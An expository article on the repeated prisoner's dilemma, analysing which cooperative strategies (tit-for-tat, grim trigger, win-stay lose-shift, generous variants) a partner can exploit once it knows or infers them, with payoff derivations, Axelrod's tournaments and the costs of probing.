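# Tit-for-tat against a partner that learns: when inferring a cooperator's strategy makes exploitation pay

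## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and its main strategies

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners under questioning that gives the game its name. In the repeated version, the same two players meet for many rounds and remember earlier ones, so each can base a move on what the other did before. Social scientists and evolutionary biologists use the repeated game as their standard model of cooperation when no authority enforces agreements.

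Memory also lets a player study the partner. Suppose Ann and Ben swap sealed parcels of goods once a week, and each can pack good stock or rubbish. Both have packed good stock for twenty weeks, and Ben now wonders what would happen if he stopped. If Ann packs good stock whatever she receives, he can cheat her every week without losing anything. If she answers each bad parcel with one of her own, he loses the next week's goods each time he cheats. If she would respond to one bad parcel by sending rubbish from then on, a single experiment would ruin a profitable arrangement. Twenty weeks of good parcels are consistent with all three strategies. The question is which kinds of cooperation survive a partner who learns the other player's strategy and then decides whether to exploit it.

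### Payoffs and the weight of the future

The usual payoffs for a single round are those in Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The player's own payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3, R = 3 | S = 0, T = 5 |
| **Player defects** | T = 5, S = 0 | P = 1, P = 1 |

T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5 in this example), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (0). The payoffs can be any four numbers that meet two conditions. The first, T > R > P > S, makes defection the better move in a single round, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The second, 2R > T + S, ensures that the players earn more from steady cooperation than from taking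 turns defecting on each other. Here, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 from steady cooperation. If T were 7, taking turns would earn each player 3.5, more than mutual cooperation.

Repetition can sustain cooperation only if the players don't know which round is the last. If both know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, because no later round remains in which to reward or punish. Both will then defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

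The discount factor, which Axelrod writes as *w*, is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Later payoffs count for less either because players care less about them or because there may be no next round. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − *w*). At *w* = 0.9 that sum is 10, so unbroken mutual cooperation is worth 30. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. A player who always defects against it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + 9 = 14.

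That defector has cheated the partner but hasn't exploited it in the stricter sense used here, which is to earn more than R per round on average while the partner earns less than R. A player who can work out its total payoff has no reason to defect for a one-off gain that is smaller than the losses that follow.

### Best responses

A strategy specifies a move, or a probability of each move, for every history the players could reach. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given partner's strategy. Axelrod's first formal result is that, when the discount factor is high enough, no strategy is a best response to every other strategy. His proof uses two partners. Against one who always defects, the best response is always to defect. Against one who uses grim trigger, cooperating until the first defection and then defecting for ever, the best response is never to defect (with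 the payoffs above, this holds once *w* reaches one half). The best opening move therefore depends on the partner, but the player has to choose it before seeing any of the partner's moves.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any discount factor. Two grim-trigger players are also in equilibrium once *w* reaches one half, so the same game can have both an equilibrium with no cooperation and one with constant cooperation. The definition also doesn't cover how either player comes to know the other's strategy. Ben could easily work out his best response if he knew Ann's strategy, but he has only twenty parcels to infer it from.

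### Strategies as vectors

Most of the strategies in this literature look back only one round. There are four things that can have happened in it, which the standard notation gives with the player's own move first: CC, CD, DC and DD. A memory-one strategy is a list of the probabilities of cooperating after each,

**p** = (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD),

together with a probability of cooperating in the opening round. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* labels the same entries by the payoff that the player has just received, in the order R, S, T, P. The two labellings agree, because each outcome gives the player a different payoff.

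| Strategy | Opening | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Always defect | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | (1, *g*, 1, *g*) |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Grim trigger | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) leave out the opening move in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* because they study endless games with occasional mistakes, where the opening move stops mattering. Without mistakes, it can matter a good deal. If two players both copy their partner's last move, but one opens with cooperation and the other with defection, they will each alternate between the two moves forever and earn an average of 2.5 a round instead of 3.

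In the rows for always cooperate, always defect and the two versions of tit-for-tat, the first entry equals the third and the second equals the fourth, because these strategies respond only to the partner's move. Baek and colleagues call such strategies reactive. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability *g*. Baek and colleagues set *g* at 1 − *c*/*b* in a simpler game where cooperating costs the player *c* and gives the partner *b*. This formula doesn't carry over directly to the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, where cooperation has no single cost because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. A common choice for *g* is about one third.

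Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) championed it under the name Pavlov as a rival to tit-for-tat. It differs from grim trigger only in the last entry, because it tries cooperating again after mutual defection. It differs from tit-for-tat in the last two entries. After defecting on a cooperator (DC), a tit-for-tat player goes back to cooperating, while a win-stay, lose-shift player, having just earned 5, defects again. In that respect it's a crude learner, since it keeps doing whatever went unpunished.

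Tit-for-two-tats defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. It can't be written as a vector of this kind because it requires memory of the last two rounds, not just one.

The two players' vectors determine the probability of each outcome in a match. If the player cooperated last round and the partner, whose vector is **q**, defected, the player now cooperates with probability p_CD. The partner cooperates with probability q_DC, because its own move is listed first, so the probability that both cooperate is p_CD × q_DC. Repeating this calculation for every pair of current and next outcomes gives a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. A player's long-run score is the average of its payoffs from the outcomes, weighted by the share of rounds the chain spends in each.

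When a partner chooses each move by flipping a coin, tit-for-tat copies the previous flip while the partner makes a new one. All four outcomes are equally likely, so tit-for-tat averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round. Always defecting would average 3. Tit-for-tat earns a quarter less because it doesn't test whether its partner's moves depend on its own.

A memory-one player gets the same score against a partner's long-memory strategy as against some particular shorter-memory strategy. William Press and Freeman Dyson proved this in 2012, and *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) uses the result to defend modelling a clever opponent as one who looks back only one round. The result assumes that both players have already settled on their strategies. The equivalent shorter-memory strategy depends on the memory-one player's vector, and a partner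 who doesn't yet know that vector needs a longer record of play to infer it.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The most famous evidence on how these strategies fare comes from two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. He reported the first in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) and the second in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Entrants submitted programs, and each program played all the others, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random.

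The first tournament had fourteen entries and matches of 200 rounds, so two programs that always cooperated with each other would each score 600 points. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won with an average of 504. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few rounds. The best of the others averaged only 401. For the second tournament, Axelrod circulated his analysis and received 62 entries. He hid the length of the matches, which he drew at random as if each round had a 0.346% chance of being the last. This amounts to a discount factor of 0.99654. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won.

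For Ben's problem, the programs that tried to learn are more interesting than the winner. One of them, DOWNING, tried to infer its partner's strategy and play the best response to it. It continually estimated how often its partner cooperated after DOWNING cooperated and after DOWNING defected, then chose whatever would pay best if those estimates were right. DOWNING finished tenth. It started with both estimates at one half, which amounts to assuming that its partner's choices don't depend on its own, so it defected in the first two rounds and many of its partners retaliated. Axelrod found that the same program with a more optimistic starting guess would have won the first tournament by a large margin.

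He also found that tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th. One of its opponents there was TESTER, a program that defected in the opening round to test its partner's response. If the partner ever defected, TESTER cooperated and then played tit-for-tat. Otherwise, it soon began defecting every other round. Because TESTER never defected twice in a row against tit-for-two-tats, tit-for-two-tats never retaliated. TESTER also exploited the revised versions of DOWNING. But it came only 46th itself, because its opening defection gained it little against partners that did retaliate.

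Tit-for-tat's two tournament victories are weaker evidence of its strength than their fame suggests, though they weren't a fluke. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code running and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times with different random seeds. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays. Another 31% went to an entry by Otto Borufsen, which mostly behaves like tit-for-tat but checks every 25 rounds whether its partner looks random or hostile, and defects if so. Programs in the original field cooperated in 75% of their moves. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 strategies, tit-for-tat fell out of the top sixteen, and strategies that researchers had trained with evolutionary algorithms took most of the leading places. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties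 of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments and found none that does well in all of them, which is roughly what one would expect from Axelrod's own proposition.

Tournament scores have a further limit that a larger field wouldn't remove, because they average results against partners that didn't know whom they were facing. Entrants knew that a random program and a copy of their own would take part, and in the second tournament they knew what had won the first, but no program learned the identity of its opponent in a given match. A high average score therefore doesn't show that a strategy would hold up against a partner that had worked out exactly what it was. Axelrod thought that tit-for-tat gained from being easy to recognise, because a partner that recognised it would see that cooperating was the way to do well. The standings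 can't settle that claim, because it is about informed partners.

### What an agent can observe

"Knowing the partner" can mean several things, and arguments about cooperation go wrong when they slide from one to another.

An agent may see its partner's moves, as Ben does when he opens the parcel and finds good stock or rubbish. Axelrod's basic model assumes that each player sees the other's moves perfectly (mistakes and hidden moves change a good deal) and sees nothing else, so both players have only the history of their own dealings to go on. While both cooperate, their moves are weak evidence about their strategies, because always cooperate, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and tit-for-two-tats all produce unbroken cooperation with one another. These strategies behave differently only after somebody defects.

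An agent may also see its partner's record with others, as when Ben asks Ann's other customers how she has treated them. Axelrod's basic model excludes this, along with any way to make a binding commitment. If no customer ever cheated Ann, Ben learns nothing new from them. If one did, he learns how she responds without having to cheat her himself, provided she would treat him the same way.

An agent may instead see the strategy itself, as Ben would if he found Ann's written instructions to her packing clerk. Unlike a record of past parcels, the instructions cover situations that have never arisen. But they may not let him predict her next move. If Ann forgives one bad parcel in three at random, Ben can know her rule perfectly and still be unsure what she will send next week.

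Programs in Axelrod's second tournament could learn about an opponent only from their current match, because they could not see its code or its record in other matches. In each round, a program received the opponent's last move, its own last move, the round number, both running scores and a random number. Anyone can now read the programs' code, and the working part of the tit-for-tat file is a single line that returns the opponent's previous move.

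## Which cooperators can be exploited once their strategy is known

Suppose Ben has found Ann's instructions to her packing clerk and knows that she will follow them. He now knows her strategy and only has to find his best response to it. Honest trading earns him R every week, for a discounted total of R/(1 − *w*). He will keep trading honestly if no other plan earns more.

If Ben averages more than R a round, he exploits Ann, because she must then average less than R. Their combined payoff in any round is at most 2R, since T + S and 2P are both smaller than 2R. With discounting, a player's average is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − *w*, so unbroken cooperation averages 3 a round at every value of *w*.

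### Always cooperate and tit-for-two-tats

If Ann always cooperates, nothing Ben does this week affects what she sends next week. He should therefore take the larger payoff by defecting in every round, which earns him 5 and her 0 each time.

Tit-for-two-tats looks safer, since Ann does retaliate if Ben cheats twice running. But he can cheat every other week and never set her off. His payoffs are then T, R, T, R and so on, with a discounted total of

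(T + *w*R)/(1 − *w*²).

Honest trading is worth (R + *w*R)/(1 − *w*²). Alternating is worth (T − R)/(1 − *w*²) more, which is positive at any discount factor. Without discounting, Ben averages 4 a round instead of 3, and Ann averages 1.5. The TESTER program exploited tit-for-two-tats in this way in Axelrod's second tournament. If *w* is below about 0.46, Ben does even better by defecting more often than every other week and accepting some retaliation.

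### Tit-for-tat

When Ann plays tit-for-tat, her next move depends only on Ben's last one. Ben therefore has no reason to vary what he does when she is about to cooperate, or what he does when she is about to defect. That leaves him three plans from the start of the game: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate, beginning with a defection.

Always defecting earns T once and P in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

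R/(1 − *w*) ≥ T + *w*P/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying through by 1 − *w* gives R ≥ T − *w*(T − P), so the condition is *w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Alternating earns T, S, T, S and so on, because Ann answers each defection just as Ben goes back to cooperating. Cooperation is at least as good if

R/(1 − *w*) ≥ (T + *w*S)/(1 − *w*²).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w*² gives R + *w*R ≥ T + *w*S, so *w* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Ben gains T − R in the week he cheats and loses R − S in the week he is punished, so the discount factor must be high enough for the later loss to outweigh the gain.

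Cooperating with tit-for-tat is a best response only if *w* meets both conditions. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two fractions are 2/4 and 2/3, so the threshold for *w* is 2/3. In *Partners or rivals?*, Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015) derived the same two fractions from a more general formula.

The second condition is easy to miss because always defecting is the obvious way to attack a cooperator. At *w* = 0.6, alternating is worth 7.81 to Ben, more than the 7.5 he gets from honest trading. He then averages 3.125 a round and Ann 1.875, so he exploits her. Always defecting is worth only 6.5 to him, so tit-for-tat would look safe if we checked only that strategy.

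### Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift

Ben gains nothing by alternating against grim trigger, because Ann never cooperates again after the first defection. His best course from then on is to defect as well, so only the comparison with always defecting matters. The threshold for that comparison is (T − R)/(T − P), or 1/2.

No punishment can lower the threshold, because Ben can secure at least P in each later round by defecting, whatever Ann does. If she cooperates until he cheats, he can therefore get at least T + *w*P/(1 − *w*) by cheating at once, which is more than he would get from honest trading when *w* is below 1/2. Hilbe and colleagues proved that if grim trigger fails to protect its user from exploitation, every other memory-one cooperator fails too.

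Win-stay, lose-shift does retaliate, but Ben can end the retaliation by defecting again. After he cheats Ann, she has earned S, so she switches to defection. If he defects that week as well, both earn P. She counts that as a loss too and switches back to cooperation, and he can cheat her again. By always defecting, Ben therefore earns T, P, T, P and so on. Cooperation is at least as good if

R/(1 − *w*) ≥ (T + *w*P)/(1 − *w*²),

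which gives *w* ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). Here that fraction is 2/2 = 1, so defection pays at any discount factor below 1. (Ben's remaining option is to cheat once and then cooperate for ever while Ann goes on defecting. It pays him only if *w* is below (T − R)/(T − S), or 2/5.)

Ben gains much less from defecting than Ann loses. At *w* = 0.9, always defecting raises his total from 30 to 31.05 and lowers hers from 30 to 4.74. Without discounting, Ben averages 3 whether he cooperates or defects, but Ann averages 3 if he cooperates and 0.5 if he defects.

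This conclusion about win-stay, lose-shift depends heavily on the payoffs. Axelrod's payoffs happen to put the strategy exactly on the boundary between being exploitable and not. If T were 4 instead of 5, its threshold would be 1/2. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) uses a game in which cooperating costs the player 1 and gives the partner 3, so that T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 0 and −1, and the threshold is also 1/2.

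### How much forgiveness Ann can afford

If Ann plays generous tit-for-tat, Ben knows *g*, the probability that she forgives a defection. He doesn't know whether she will forgive any particular bad parcel, so he compares expected payoffs. We start with the game without discounting.

If he always defects, Ann cooperates in a fraction *g* of rounds and he averages *g*T + (1 − *g*)P. This is no more than R if

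*g* ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

If he alternates, he gets T for certain in the weeks he cheats, because he cooperated the week before. In the other weeks he cooperates and gets R if Ann forgives him and S if she doesn't. His average is half of T + *g*R + (1 − *g*)S, which is no more than R if

*g* ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

The two limits are 1/2 and 1/3, so Ann can forgive at most one defection in three. If she forgives with probability *g* = 0.4, Ben would average 3.1 by alternating between cooperation and defection. When *g* is above 0.6, he does best by always defecting.

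Discounting lowers the limit on forgiveness. For *w* below 1, the same comparison with alternation gives *g* ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(*w*(R − S)), or 1 − 2/(3*w*) here. At *w* = 0.9, Ann can forgive only about 26% of defections, and at *w* = 2/3 she can't forgive any. The common choice of one third is thus safe only without discounting, and even then it leaves Ben indifferent between alternating and cooperating.

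The table collects these results. Its last column uses Stewart and Plotkin's payoffs, for which the limit on *g* is 1 − *c*/*b*, the value Baek and colleagues set for generous tit-for-tat.

| Ann's strategy | Ben's best alternative to cooperating | Cooperating is a best response if | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 3, 2, 0, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | Never | Never | Never |
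| Tit-for-two-tats | Alternate, or defect more often if *w* is low | Never | Never | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Alternate or always defect | *w* ≥ the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S) | *w* ≥ 2/3 | *w* ≥ 1/3 |
| Grim trigger | Always defect | *w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) | *w* ≥ 1/2 | *w* ≥ 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Always defect, or cheat once and then cooperate if *w* is low | *w* ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) | *w* = 1 only | *w* ≥ 1/2 |
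| Generous tit-for-tat, no discounting | Alternate or always defect | *g* ≤ the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P) | *g* ≤ 1/3 | *g* ≤ 2/3 |

### Exploiting a partner and outscoring it

A player who always defects against tit-for-tat finishes ahead of it but scores far less than it would by cooperating. Over 200 rounds without discounting, the defector scores 204 and the tit-for-tat player 199, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated.

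Ben's lead over Ann, who plays tit-for-tat, can never exceed T − S, or 5 points in total, however long the match lasts or however clever he is. When Ben defects several weeks in a row, Ann cooperates only in the first of those weeks, which puts him T − S ahead. To exploit her again, he must first cooperate in a week when she defects, which gives back the T − S. So he is always either level or ahead by T − S, and tit-for-tat never finishes ahead of its partner. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2014) showed in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* that even a very sophisticated opponent can't beat tit-for-tat in any symmetric game with two players and two moves.

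Generous tit-for-tat doesn't cap a partner's lead in this way. If Ann forgives a quarter of defections and Ben always defects, he averages 2 a round and she averages 0.75, so his lead grows by an average of 1.25 a round without limit. He still hasn't exploited her, because he'd average 3 by cooperating, and he has no reason to defect if he cares only about his own score. Stewart and Plotkin describe a wider family of generous strategies with this feature, whose users earn less than their partners whenever mutual cooperation fails.

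Conversely, a cap on how far a partner can get ahead doesn't protect a cooperator when future rounds count for little. At *w* = 0.6, Ben exploits tit-for-tat by alternating, although his discounted lead over the whole game is only 3.125 points.

### Partners and rivals

So far, each strategy has needed its own calculation. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a test that covers almost every memory-one strategy that keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation, in the game without discounting. It rests on a piece of bookkeeping. Over a long match, Ann must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as she switches back. If p_CC = 1, she stops cooperating only after Ben cheats her (CD), and starts again only after DC or DD. Writing v_CD for the share of rounds that end in CD, and so on,

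(1 − p_CD)v_CD = p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD.

Ben's average exceeds R by

(T − R)v_CD − (R − S)v_DC − (R − P)v_DD.

The first equation limits how often he can cheat her for each round in which she defects. Using it to replace v_CD in the second expression shows that he can't average more than R if

(T − R)p_DC ≤ (R − S)(1 − p_CD) and (T − R)p_DD ≤ (R − P)(1 − p_CD).

Nothing here depends on how Ben chooses his moves, so a longer memory or a cleverer plan won't help him. (The test requires p_CD to be below 1. If Ann always cooperates after being cheated, Ben can simply go on cheating her.)

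Akin shows that if Ann's strategy fails the test, at least one of two simple replies will earn Ben more than R and leave her with less. One is to always defect. The other is to defect after mutual cooperation and cooperate after anything else, so that Ben defects, cooperates until Ann does too, and then defects again.

Akin calls Ann's strategy "good" if she cooperates after mutual cooperation and Ben can't average R or more unless she averages R too. Her strategy is good only if both inequalities are strict. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are good, and so is generous tit-for-tat with *g* below 1/3. Win-stay, lose-shift is good only if T − R is less than R − P. With Axelrod's payoffs the two are equal, which is why Ben could defect without lowering his own average and leave Ann with 0.5.

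Akin's definition of "good" is weaker than the ordinary meaning of the word. If Ben cheats a grim-trigger player once and then cooperates forever to make up for it, the grim-trigger player gets 5 in every later round and Ben gets nothing. Grim trigger is still good by this definition because Ben's payoff ends up below R.

Hilbe and colleagues thought "good" was too general, so they called these strategies partners. They also extended the definition to games with discounting. A partner strategy is never the first to defect, and if its user averages less than R, so does the other player. They contrast it with a competitive strategy, whose user never earns less than the other player. Competitive players are the "rivals" in the title of *Partners or rivals?*, and later work uses that name for their strategies. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* lists "unbeatable" and "defensible"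 as other names for them.

With discounting, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival. A partner strategy has to open with cooperation, which lets a permanent defector get ahead in the first round and stay ahead. A rival strategy therefore can't be the first to cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues show that a memory-one strategy must open with defection and satisfy p_DD = 0 and *w*(p_CD + p_DC) ≤ 1 to be a rival. Tit-for-tat meets these conditions if it opens with defection instead of cooperation. No opponent can then outscore it, but two players who use it will defect forever and each earn 1 per round.

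Without discounting, a lead of 5 points does not affect the long-run average, so ordinary tit-for-tat counts as both a partner and a rival. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* points out that this holds only if neither player makes a move by mistake.

### What Ann gains or loses by being understood

Axelrod thought tit-for-tat gained from being easy to recognise. He was right about any partner whose discount factor is at least 2/3. Suppose the discount factor, *w*, is 0.9 and Ben, knowing nothing about Ann, trades honestly out of caution. Ann gets 30 whichever cooperative strategy she follows. If Ben instead reads her instructions before the first parcel, her total falls to 0 if she always cooperates and to about 14.2 if she plays tit-for-two-tats. It stays at 30 if she plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

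A retaliatory cooperator can gain when its partner knows its strategy. DOWNING, a learning program from Axelrod's first tournament, opened with two defections, which would permanently end cooperation with a grim-trigger player. If DOWNING kept defecting after that, the grim-trigger player would get 9 at *w* = 0.9. If DOWNING had known the strategy, it would have cooperated from the start, and both players would have got 30.

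Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reach a similar conclusion about partners who use extortionate strategies, which fix a player's surplus over P at a chosen multiple of the other player's. They identify "unbending" strategies against which an extortioner earns less as it demands a more unequal split. An extortioner therefore earns the most against a fixed unbending player by offering an equal split. But their result compares only extortionate replies. Win-stay, lose-shift is one of their unbending strategies, yet a partner who knows a player is using it can still hold that player to 0.5 a round by always defecting, without losing anything.

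All of this assumes that Ann will retaliate, but with tit-for-tat she may not want to. Suppose Ben also plays tit-for-tat, but cheats her once at *w* = 0.9. If she retaliates, they will take turns defecting, and she will get about 26.3 from then on. If she lets it pass, they will return to cooperation and she will get 30. Ben therefore has less to fear if he expects her to reconsider than if he knows that the clerk will carry out her instructions. Grim trigger doesn't have this weakness, because once both players are defecting for ever, neither can gain by being the only one to stop.

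### Short horizons and departures

If *w* is the chance of another round, a match lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Grim trigger's threshold of 1/2 therefore means an average of two rounds, and tit-for-tat's threshold of 2/3 means an average of three. At *w* = 0.6, the average is 2.5 rounds, and Ben exploits tit-for-tat but not grim trigger. At *w* = 0.4, he exploits grim trigger too, because cheating earns him 5.67 and cooperating only 5, so Ann is worse off if Ben learns her strategy, whichever of these she has chosen.

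A known last round does less damage if Ann's strategy stays fixed. Over exactly ten rounds without discounting, Ben's best response to tit-for-tat or grim trigger is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth. He scores 32 and Ann scores 27, compared with 30 each if he always cooperated. Defecting in the ninth round too would lower his total to 30. Against tit-for-two-tats, he can defect in rounds 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 without retaliation, and he scores 42 to Ann's 12. These figures assume that Ann doesn't adjust to the deadline. If she does, cooperation can unravel from the last round backwards.

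Ben may also know that he is leaving without Ann knowing it. The *w* in every threshold above is Ben's discount factor, not Ann's, because he is the one deciding whether to cheat. If he has a 40% chance of moving away after each parcel, his discount factor is at most 0.6, and he will profit by alternating against tit-for-tat even if Ann expects to trade with him for years. When he knows that he is packing his last parcel, his discount factor is 0. He gains 2 by filling it with rubbish, and she loses 3. Grim trigger then protects her no better than tit-for-tat, because she has no later move in which to punish him.

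## How an agent infers its partner's strategy, and what testing costs

Ben will seldom get to read the clerk's instructions, so he usually has to infer the strategy from the parcels alone. Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger are observationally equivalent, meaning they produce the same record, until somebody defects. If Ann plays grim trigger, Ben would have to defect to find out, and his defection would end the trade.

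### Updating beliefs over a list of types

Suppose Ben can list the strategies Ann might be following, which game theorists call her possible types. He gives each type a starting probability, or prior, and revises it by Bayes's rule as parcels arrive:

P(type | record) = P(type) × P(record | type) / P(record).

P(record | type) is the chance that a player of that type would have sent those parcels, given what Ben sent her. P(record) is the average of those chances over all types, weighted by each type's prior.

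Suppose Ben's priors are 20% for always cooperate, 50% for tit-for-tat and 30% for grim trigger. As long as he sends good parcels, all three types are certain to send twenty good ones back, so P(record | type) is 1 for each and his probabilities don't change. The record is still strong evidence against some other kinds of partner. A clerk who tossed a coin over each parcel would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of sending twenty good ones.

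If Ben sends one bad parcel and Ann answers with a good one, Ben can rule out tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Random forgiveness makes the inference slower. If Ben thinks always cooperate and generous tit-for-tat with *g* = 1/3 are equally likely, one forgiven defection raises the probability of always cooperate to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. A single retaliation would show that Ann is playing generous tit-for-tat.

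The choice of test matters too. In the table, Ben defects in week 1 and then either cooperates twice (D, C, C) or defects again before cooperating (D, D, C). The entries are Ann's moves in weeks 2, 3 and 4.

| Ann's strategy | Ben plays D, C, C | Ben plays D, D, C |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C, C, C | C, C, C |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C, C, C | C, D, C |
| Tit-for-tat | D, C, C | D, D, C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, D, D | D, C, C |
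| Grim trigger | D, D, D | D, D, D |

One defection followed by cooperation can't distinguish win-stay, lose-shift from grim trigger, because a win-stay, lose-shift player returns to cooperating only if Ben defects while she is defecting. The second test separates all five strategies, but whether it's worth running depends on how much payoff Ben loses by running it.

### What a probe costs

A probe is a move made to find out how the partner reacts. Take *w* = 0.9, where trading honestly for ever is worth 30. Ben's plan is to defect once, send a good parcel the following week, and then play the best response to whatever he has learned. He has to pack that second parcel before he sees Ann's reaction, because the parcels cross. Payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 in every round are worth 50, 30 and 10, so his totals are:

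- against always cooperate, 5 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 50 = 48.2;
- against tit-for-tat, 5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3;
- against grim trigger, 5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 13.1.

Let *x* be the probability that Ann always cooperates. If the only alternative is tit-for-tat, probing pays when

48.2*x* + 29.3(1 − *x*) > 30,

which means when *x* is above about 4%. If the only alternative is grim trigger, 13.1 takes the place of 29.3 and *x* has to exceed about 48%. The same twenty good parcels can therefore justify a probe or forbid it, depending on which kind of retaliation Ben fears.

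The good parcel in the second week is meant to restore cooperation, but it can't do so with grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection. If Ben knows that grim trigger is the only alternative to always cooperate, he does better to defect in the second week as well, which lowers the threshold to about 44%. If the alternative is tit-for-tat, a second defection is worth the risk only if he already puts the probability of always cooperate at 46% or more. If he thinks all three types are equally likely, his best plan for probing is worth about 30.15, hardly more than honest trading.

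Ben gains nothing by waiting, because each peaceful week leaves his beliefs and the value of the probe unchanged. If the probe is worth more than 30, he loses by putting it off. A partner who is ever going to probe should do it at the start, as TESTER did in Axelrod's second tournament. If twenty weeks have passed without a probe, Ben either judged it not worthwhile or has since changed his mind about Ann or about the future.

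A patient partner has no reason to cheat Ann if he knows she plays tit-for-tat, but he has more reason to test her if he doesn't know. A probe against tit-for-tat loses Ben 3*w* − 2 points, which is never more than 1, while finding out that Ann always cooperates gains him 2 points in every later round. As *w* approaches 1, the minimum probability that Ann always cooperates needed to justify a probe therefore falls towards zero. If she might instead play grim trigger, the loss from a probe also lasts for ever, and the threshold approaches (R − P)/(T − P), or one half.

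Powers and Shoham point out in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* that no learner can do as well as the best response against both grim trigger and always cooperate. To tell the two apart, a learner must defect at least once, and after that grim trigger never cooperates again.

### Deterring probes and forgiving mistakes

Ann can't tell a probe from an accident. If Ben's clerk packs the wrong crate one week and sends good stock the next, Ann receives the same parcels that a prober would have sent. If goods can also spoil on the road, she can't be sure that Ben sent a bad parcel at all. A harsh response that makes Ben lose more by probing therefore also makes Ann lose more after an honest mistake.

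Some strategies punish defection more harshly than tit-for-tat but less harshly than grim trigger. Piccolo and Squillero (2011), in *Adaptive opponent modelling for the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, describe one called Soft Grudger, which answers a defection with four of its own and then cooperates. The table gives both players' totals at *w* = 0.9 when Ben defects once, cooperates the next week and then plays his best response. The last column assumes that Ben knows which retaliator he would face if Ann doesn't always cooperate.

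| Ann's strategy | Ben's total | Ann's total | Probing pays if the chance of always cooperate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 48.2 | 2.7 | – |
| Tit-for-tat | 29.3 | 28.8 | 4% |
| Soft Grudger | 24.9 | 24.4 | 22% |
| Grim trigger | 13.1 | 12.6 | 48% |

A tit-for-tat player loses 1.2 points out of 30 from one slip, while a grim-trigger player loses more than half her total. But grim trigger deters anyone who thinks the chance of finding a pushover is below about 50% from probing.

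But harsh punishment deters partners only if they expect it. Ben decides whether to probe based on what he believes about traders in general, since Ann's record of cooperation doesn't show how she would retaliate. If most retaliators in the trade are mild, he will probe, and Ann, if she plays grim trigger, will lose all later cooperation with him without having deterred him. If most are severe, he will leave everyone alone, including the traders who would have forgiven him. So a secret policy of harsh punishment mostly hurts the trader who adopts it, and any benefit goes to the others. Ann therefore has a reason to announce a harsh rule if she can make the announcement believable, and to use a mild one otherwise.

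### Inferring a machine from its behaviour

If Ben doesn't have a short list of types, he can instead assume that Ann follows a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state specifies Ann's move, and Ben's move determines which state comes next. Always cooperating needs only one state. Tit-for-tat needs two, because Ann switches to a defecting state when Ben defects and returns to the cooperating state when he cooperates. Grim trigger also has two states, but Ann never leaves the defecting one.

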